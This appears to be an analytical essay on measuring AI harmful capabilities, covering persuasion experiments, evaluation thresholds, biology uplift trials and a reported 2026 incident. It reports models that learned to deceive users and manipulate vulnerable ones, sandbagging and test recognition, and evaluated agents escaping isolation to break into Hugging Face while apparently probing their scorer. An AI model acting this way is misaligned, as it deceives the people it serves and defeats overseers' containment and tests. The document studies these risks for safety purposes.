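Persuasion has the best human baseline of the three skills. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to change the views of 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and then rated it again. Participants did not learn whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect by comparing the ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

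The human persuaders included ordinary paid volunteers, tournament winners, professional canvassers and champion debaters. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which proposals to argue about, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

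| Persuaders | Number of people | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Within the experiments with the debaters, where the AI did a little better than it did overall, its lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the volunteers, tournament winners or debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to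 34% for the groups of people.

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked each participant to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation could still matter a great deal when the decision follows immediately, as it does in a fraud.

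The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. This suggests that making more claims may help persuade people, but 13 averages are not many, and the limit changed the AI's speed and message length as well as its number of claims.

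So the AI outperforms expert debaters only when it can use its speed. Slowing it down helps explain the result, but someone using it to persuade people would have no reason to slow it down. The human persuaders had a small artificial handicap, though, because they could not paste in prepared text.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues scored only persuasion, a dual-use skill. They cite separate experiments in which AI persuaded people both to give up conspiracy theories and to adopt them.

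The experiments covered typed conversations between strangers. Participants were paid and stayed for a median of 14 minutes. A friend, a doctor or an experienced salesperson talking face to face might do much better than the debaters. People might not spend 14 minutes on an unwanted message from an AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues used general commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They instructed the models to rely on information but didn't train them for persuasion. The developers may have included persuasive writing in the original training, but the models could learn to persuade without a laboratory scoring millions of attempts to change someone's mind.

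### Manipulation learned from approval

A model can also learn to manipulate when it is trained for something else, such as user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn approval from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, it encouraged users who wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use.

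The most worrying result came when only 2% of the users in the second setting were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. For example, if honest advice scored 0.8 with an ordinary user and 0.2 with a vulnerable one, and manipulation scored 0.1 and 0.9, the model would score highest by manipulating only the vulnerable user.

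| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

Targeting improves the average by only 0.014, but training favours any improvement. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would see a slightly better product. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language often did not detect the change either. Adding safety examples to training barely reduced the harm. Using another model to remove bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

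Williams and colleagues had no human baseline, and they designed the vulnerable users to be gullible. Their experiment shows that this kind of training can find an existing weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are or whether the manipulation would work on real people. A milder version did occur with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered people excessively. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

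Other researchers have deliberately trained models to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, this training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### Skill by design and skill as a by-product

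The second argument predicts skills that engineers train for on purpose, such as air combat. But as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, skill at computer intrusion and persuasion has mostly been a side effect of training models to write software and answer questions.

This supports the argument's conclusion but makes its first premise less important. If a machine out-persuades champion debaters, then such a machine is possible, whatever its makers intended. But if useful training can produce a harmful skill, nobody needs to specify the harm first. A ban on training machines for harmful objectives would have stopped Heron's fighter pilot but probably not GPT-6 Astra.

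Wei's conditions are also less predictive when a skill arises as a by-product of other training. They imply that persuasion is harder to optimise than intrusion, which may be true when engineers train directly for persuasion. But general models exceeded skilled persuaders without such training, because they had already learned to produce relevant claims very quickly. A harm being hard to score therefore offers little protection if the skills behind it are useful and easy to train.

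Specialised systems have not always become skilled sooner than general ones. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an earlier system designed for debating, IBM's Project Debater, could not match professional debaters. Project Debater gave speeches to an audience, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the one Hackenburg and colleagues report. Newer specialised systems tend to start from general models. DeepDebater, the subject of *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), divides the research and argument for a competitive debate among several language-model agents, organising a skill that the underlying models already had.

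Air combat is different because ordinary work gives a model little practice at flying a fighter, and an air force has good reason to pay for a specialised program. The same may hold for other physical skills that have few peaceful uses.

A harmful skill that comes with useful ones is hard to remove without damaging them, so companies mostly train their models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them. This gives a company some control over a model that runs on its own computers, but much less over an open-weight model, which users can run and retrain themselves. The British and American evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in their tests. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months on security tasks. Haigh expects open models to reach skills comparable to Astra's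 during 2027.

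## Measuring harmful capacities, and the risk that the test becomes a target

Governments know how quickly AI models are getting better at breaking into computers because AISI found a way to score break-ins. This suggests a reply to the second argument. If engineers can define a harmful capacity well enough to build it, testers can define it well enough to notice it early. In full, the reply runs:

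1. Where a harmful capacity has a specification, testers can measure it.
2. They can do so repeatedly, during training and before anyone outside the company uses the model.
3. The capacity grows gradually, so a rising score gives warning before the model becomes dangerous.
4. Developers and governments can decide in advance what to do at a given level, and will do it when the time comes.
5. So people can manage the danger from any harmful capacity that has a specification.

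Someone who gives this reply accepts the second argument's first premise, that machines may exceed people at harming, and claims only that people will see this coming and can prepare for it. Many AI companies have committed to something similar. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 with published frameworks that describe what they will test for and which precautions they will take.

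### From a harm to a threshold

OpenAI has recently had to apply its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability must meet five criteria to qualify, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. This criterion is sensible in a policy based on thresholds, but it leaves out harms, however serious, that lack a good test, such as a slow loss of trust in institutions. Persuasion isn't on the list either, even though models have out-persuaded champion debaters.

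To measure a harmful capacity, a company needs a substitute task, because it can't let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it succeeds. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used ExploitBench, a benchmark of how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a private test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

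Testers want to measure the best performance a determined user could get, so they usually switch off safeguards and supply useful tools. OpenAI's published results come from the version of Astra for approved security work, which has fewer restrictions than the ordinary one. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes more thorough methods, such as testing a version that doesn't refuse requests or making small changes to a model's parameters. For open-weight models, it recommends retraining the model for harm before release to see what criminals could do with it, which requires the developer to build a harmful model, at least briefly.

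The result then needs a standard of comparison. Sometimes this is what people can do without the model, but OpenAI's standard for cybersecurity is fixed. A model reaches the Critical level, the higher of two, if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
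- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Neither condition depends on how the model compares with people. A model could meet both and still be worse than the best experts, or it could outperform most experts and meet neither.

No benchmark covers "many" critical systems, so OpenAI added assessments led by experts. In these, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold. It had to use some judgement to generalise from a few products to "many" systems, though its conclusion went against its commercial interest.

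In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out critical capabilities in its model Astra. This is a cautious way to use a threshold, because it puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. Over the following weeks, without waiting to be sure, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained it to refuse more requests, and restricted its most advanced security skills to a small group of testers.

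These precautions are imperfect. On OpenAI's tests with prompts meant to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, a person who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, although filters outside the model might catch it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive computer security.

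### Why help for novices can matter more than beating experts

In biology and chemistry, the main worry is that a model will help someone who could not otherwise do much harm. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other tools available. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

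A value of 1 means the AI makes no difference. The people without AI must still have search engines, manuals and other ordinary tools, or the ratio will overstate the model's effect by including help that anyone can find online.

The table uses made-up figures for a harmful task at which the model alone never matches an expert.

| Group | Number of people | Success without AI | Success with AI | U | Extra people who could succeed |
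|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,000 | 80% | 84% | 1.05 | 40 |
| Trained students | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 2 | 1,000 |
| Novices | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 9,000 |

Hardly any of these people would want to do harm, but the model has increased the number who could from 2,800 to 12,840 without exceeding any expert. Conversely, a pocket calculator exceeds everyone at arithmetic but gives nobody any uplift, because everyone already has one.

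The ratio can mislead when few people succeed without help. If nobody does, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But a small trial can produce an infinite U even when some people could succeed without the model. If none of 76 people succeeds unaided, for example, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%.

They also want testers to measure the model working alone. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time, the model 40%, and the two together 45%. U is then 4.5, but the person adds only five percentage points to the model's own success rate. A criminal using this model would need little skill or patience. For harm that a model does with no human user, the relevant measure is the model's own performance, not uplift.

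Vaccaro and colleagues complain that AI companies use different tasks and criteria to measure uplift, often with too few participants or no proper comparison group. The best exception so far is a trial in a real laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of a type that researchers use in gene therapy. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught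 either group the methods, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), and five without AI did (6.6%). Nine successes are far too few to tell whether the AI helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

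Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a second analysis. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% chance that the effect is positive. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

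Some smaller results point the same way. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the group without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and participants who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

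Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing such trials to detect a fivefold uplift. Here, that would have meant about a third of the AI group completing the core tasks. Both intervals end well below five, so the result is fairly reassuring by that standard. But a 1.4-fold uplift is still compatible with the data and could matter if enough people made serious attempts.

The trial shows that in mid-2025, models with expert-level scores on written biology tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It cannot show how much current models would help, because GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, later models may make fewer errors with DNA, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

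Part of the explanation may be less out of date than the numbers. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. A better text model wouldn't necessarily solve that problem, though a model that could comment on live video of the work might. The trial also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

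A large trial takes months, and companies release new models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores alone. This could save a lot of time, but it needs more trials than anyone has run. It also fails once models reach the top of the benchmarks, because the predicted uplift stops rising even if the models keep improving.

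### What a low score leaves open

A model that shows no sign of a harmful capacity in a test may still have it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues state that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on how badly the model could behave.

The model may also recognise the test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that the results were not reliable evidence about the model's alignment, because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. That finding concerns the model's behaviour rather than its skill, but a model that can recognise a test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may notice tests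 more often, than the company believes.

Proxy tasks raise a different problem, a special case of construct validity. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a proxy only if it explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. This is a modest requirement, since it can leave almost 75% of the variation unexplained. No one can ethically test whether performance on the most similar safe task predicts performance on the harmful one.

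Models also quickly approach full scores on tests of harmful capacities. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A full score is still useful as a warning, but testers can't use it to tell how far a model's abilities exceed the test or whether its successor is more dangerous. OpenAI had to build a new test for Astra, and AISI's harder network was beaten the first time it was used.

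The reply's third step is therefore doubtful. If a company tests every few months and scores nearly triple between tests, a model can go from clearly below a threshold to clearly above it without anyone noticing that it was getting close.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report records changes to two of its thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its whole framework. The first thresholds were partly guesses, so companies should be willing to correct them. But the company that profits from a model usually also picks the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and a threshold is a weak limit if that same company can change it when a model reaches it.

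### Why a test of harm can also train for it

The central objection to the reply is that an automatic test of a harmful capacity is a verifier, which is what someone needs to train a machine for that capacity. A tester only records the score, but a trainer uses it to adjust the model and repeats the process thousands of times. Both can use the same scoring software, as happened with the drug company's toxicity predictor.

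A criminal could download an open-weight model and train it on a public test, and a company might do the same to build a product for defenders. The questions might also end up in a model's training data because somebody posted them online, in which case the model may learn the answers without learning the skill. If a model can solve 60% of such problems and has memorised the answers to half the test, it will score 80%. The extra 20 points are a false alarm, which wastes effort but adds little danger. Training on varied problems with automatic scoring is worse, because it raises the score by making the model more capable.

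Publishing a test for a harmful capacity helps trainers more when they have few other ways to measure that capacity. In computer security, one more benchmark changes little, because public databases already describe many known flaws, and anyone can install old software and check whether an attack on it works. In biology, a quick and accurate score for success in the laboratory would be rare and valuable, so publishing one could do real damage.

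The trial by Hong and colleagues would be nearly useless for training a model. It involved up to 5,967 four-hour sessions and produced nine complete successes, but a training run may need millions of scored attempts. As Wei's verifier's law implies when applied to safety, slow, realistic trials with people reveal the most about actual harm but are the hardest to train on. The fast automatic tests that are convenient for checking every new version of a model are also convenient for training one.

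Using the test as a target can do harm even when the aim is to make a model safer. Suppose a developer trains a model until it fails a test of dangerous knowledge. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have learned only to give wrong answers to questions like those in the test. In the second case, the low score would be falsely reassuring, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

### Ways to limit the damage

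Developers can try to protect the test or to weaken the model.

| Measure | What it is meant to do | Use against open-weight models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld questions | Keep developers and criminals from training on the test | Some | Outsiders can't check the test |
| Proxy questions | Avoid publishing dangerous material | Some | Less certain results |
| Restricted access | Keep dangerous skills from most users | None after release | Delays for honest users |
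| Data filtering | Stop the model from learning dangerous material | Good for some harms | Loss of useful skills |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge after training | Poor so far | False confidence |

The simplest way to keep a test from becoming a target is to withhold its questions. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping test materials secure and maintaining them over time so that developers can't game them. OpenAI's private test for Astra helped with the worry about leaked answers, but OpenAI owned the test and could still train on similar problems. It would be better for outsiders to hold the questions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe systems in which the evaluator never sees the model's parameters and the developer never sees the exact test. However, faulty questions can go unnoticed for longer when they are secret, and each set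 loses its value once it leaks.

Proxy questions cover a harmless subject closely related to the dangerous one, so they are safer to publish. A proxy is most likely to predict the harmful skill when both depend on the same abilities, but then practice on the proxy may improve the harmful skill too. Two skills can also improve together simply because models get bigger, and in that case practice on one may not improve the other.

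Restricted access has produced the most impressive results so far. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown. If the maintainers work fast enough, they can repair such flaws before criminals have a comparable model.

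These are the company's own figures, and they also show that reaching a threshold rules out very little. OpenAI built a system for exploiting flaws, rated it Critical and sold access to it. The rating determined who could use the model but did not stop OpenAI from building it. Restricting access also mainly delays the wider spread of such capabilities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill.

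Data filtering removes dangerous material before a model learns from it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report some evidence that filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. That makes sense, because a complicated procedure depends on many pieces of specialised knowledge, while a model can work out how to be offensive from ordinary language. The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model.

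No filter catches everything in a dataset as large as the ones companies train on, and a model with web access can look up some of what was removed. Filtering also works much better for some harms than for others. A company could leave out specialised papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good general assistant, but not if it left out programming to prevent hacking.

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse unlearning. This suggests that the methods mostly make knowledge harder to reach without deleting it. Unlearning may still stop a casual user, but for a model that anyone can download and retrain, it is weak evidence that a dangerous skill is gone. To check whether unlearning worked, testers should try to retrain the skill as well as repeat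 the test that the model has been trained to fail.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a test of harmful capacities itself caused harm. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of several models when they got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, but they broke into its systems and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

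Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, as well as Hugging Face, the agents got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. CyberScoop reports that the underlying behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

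METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, the test itself had become the agents' target, which is a more literal case than Goodhart had in mind.

The test gave the models hacking as a task, removed some of their safeguards, and ran them on machines from which they managed to reach other people's computers. The models already had the skill, but the test helped to bring together the disposition, means and weak defences that turn a capacity into a threat.

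OpenAI believes, based on later experiments, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That may well be true, but testers deliberately remove such safeguards. The more faithfully a test reproduces what a determined attacker could achieve, the more dangerous it is to run, and the more the tester depends on containment that the model may be skilled at breaking.

The company has since built a test based on the incident. It uses the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and checks whether models attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI had given this kind of behaviour special attention in Astra's training, and the model might recognise such a test.

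OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and Astra's results as reasons for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access, monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also tests its barriers by having its strongest models try to escape. Isolation makes testing safer but somewhat less realistic, because tests without internet access can't measure everything a model could do with it.

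### Whether measuring lowers the danger

Whether testing does more good than harm depends mostly on whether anyone acts on the results. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company's new model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm if released untested. Tests detect the danger 70% of the time, the company responds properly to 80% of the warnings, and a proper response removes three quarters of the risk. Testing then lowers the risk by 0.84 percentage points (2 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). If accidents during tests and misuse of the tests add 0.3 points, testing is still clearly worthwhile. But if the company responds properly to only 20% of the warnings, the benefit falls to 0.21 points and testing does more harm than good.

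OpenAI delayed Astra because it couldn't rule out a danger, but it let an evaluation continue after an alarm. Competition makes it tempting to continue, since a company that stops may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Two proposals from December 2026 address this. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to run mandatory tests, and regulators to have the power to block both releases and internal training. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety measures, though no incident had prompted the delay. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI has asked the leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds and to prove that their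 safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. If developers followed a common rule, a cautious company would lose less by waiting.

OpenAI suggests basing these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has an advantage over tests of harm because companies already train their models to predict text, and criminals would learn nothing new from a published score. It also suits harmful skills that arise as by-products of general ability. But it doesn't reveal which harms a model is capable of, and OpenAI concedes that no measure of intelligence guarantees that people can control a model.

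For general-purpose models, measuring harmful skills probably lowers the danger. Companies will keep making these models better at programming and reasoning whether or not anyone tests for harm, so without tests the harmful skills would still grow and fewer people would know. The case for measuring is weaker for narrow skills that ordinary training doesn't develop and that criminals can't easily score for themselves, such as some kinds of laboratory work. A detailed automatic test of such a skill could give someone the scoring method they need to train a model in it, so a slow trial with human volunteers and a harmless virus is a safer way to measure it.
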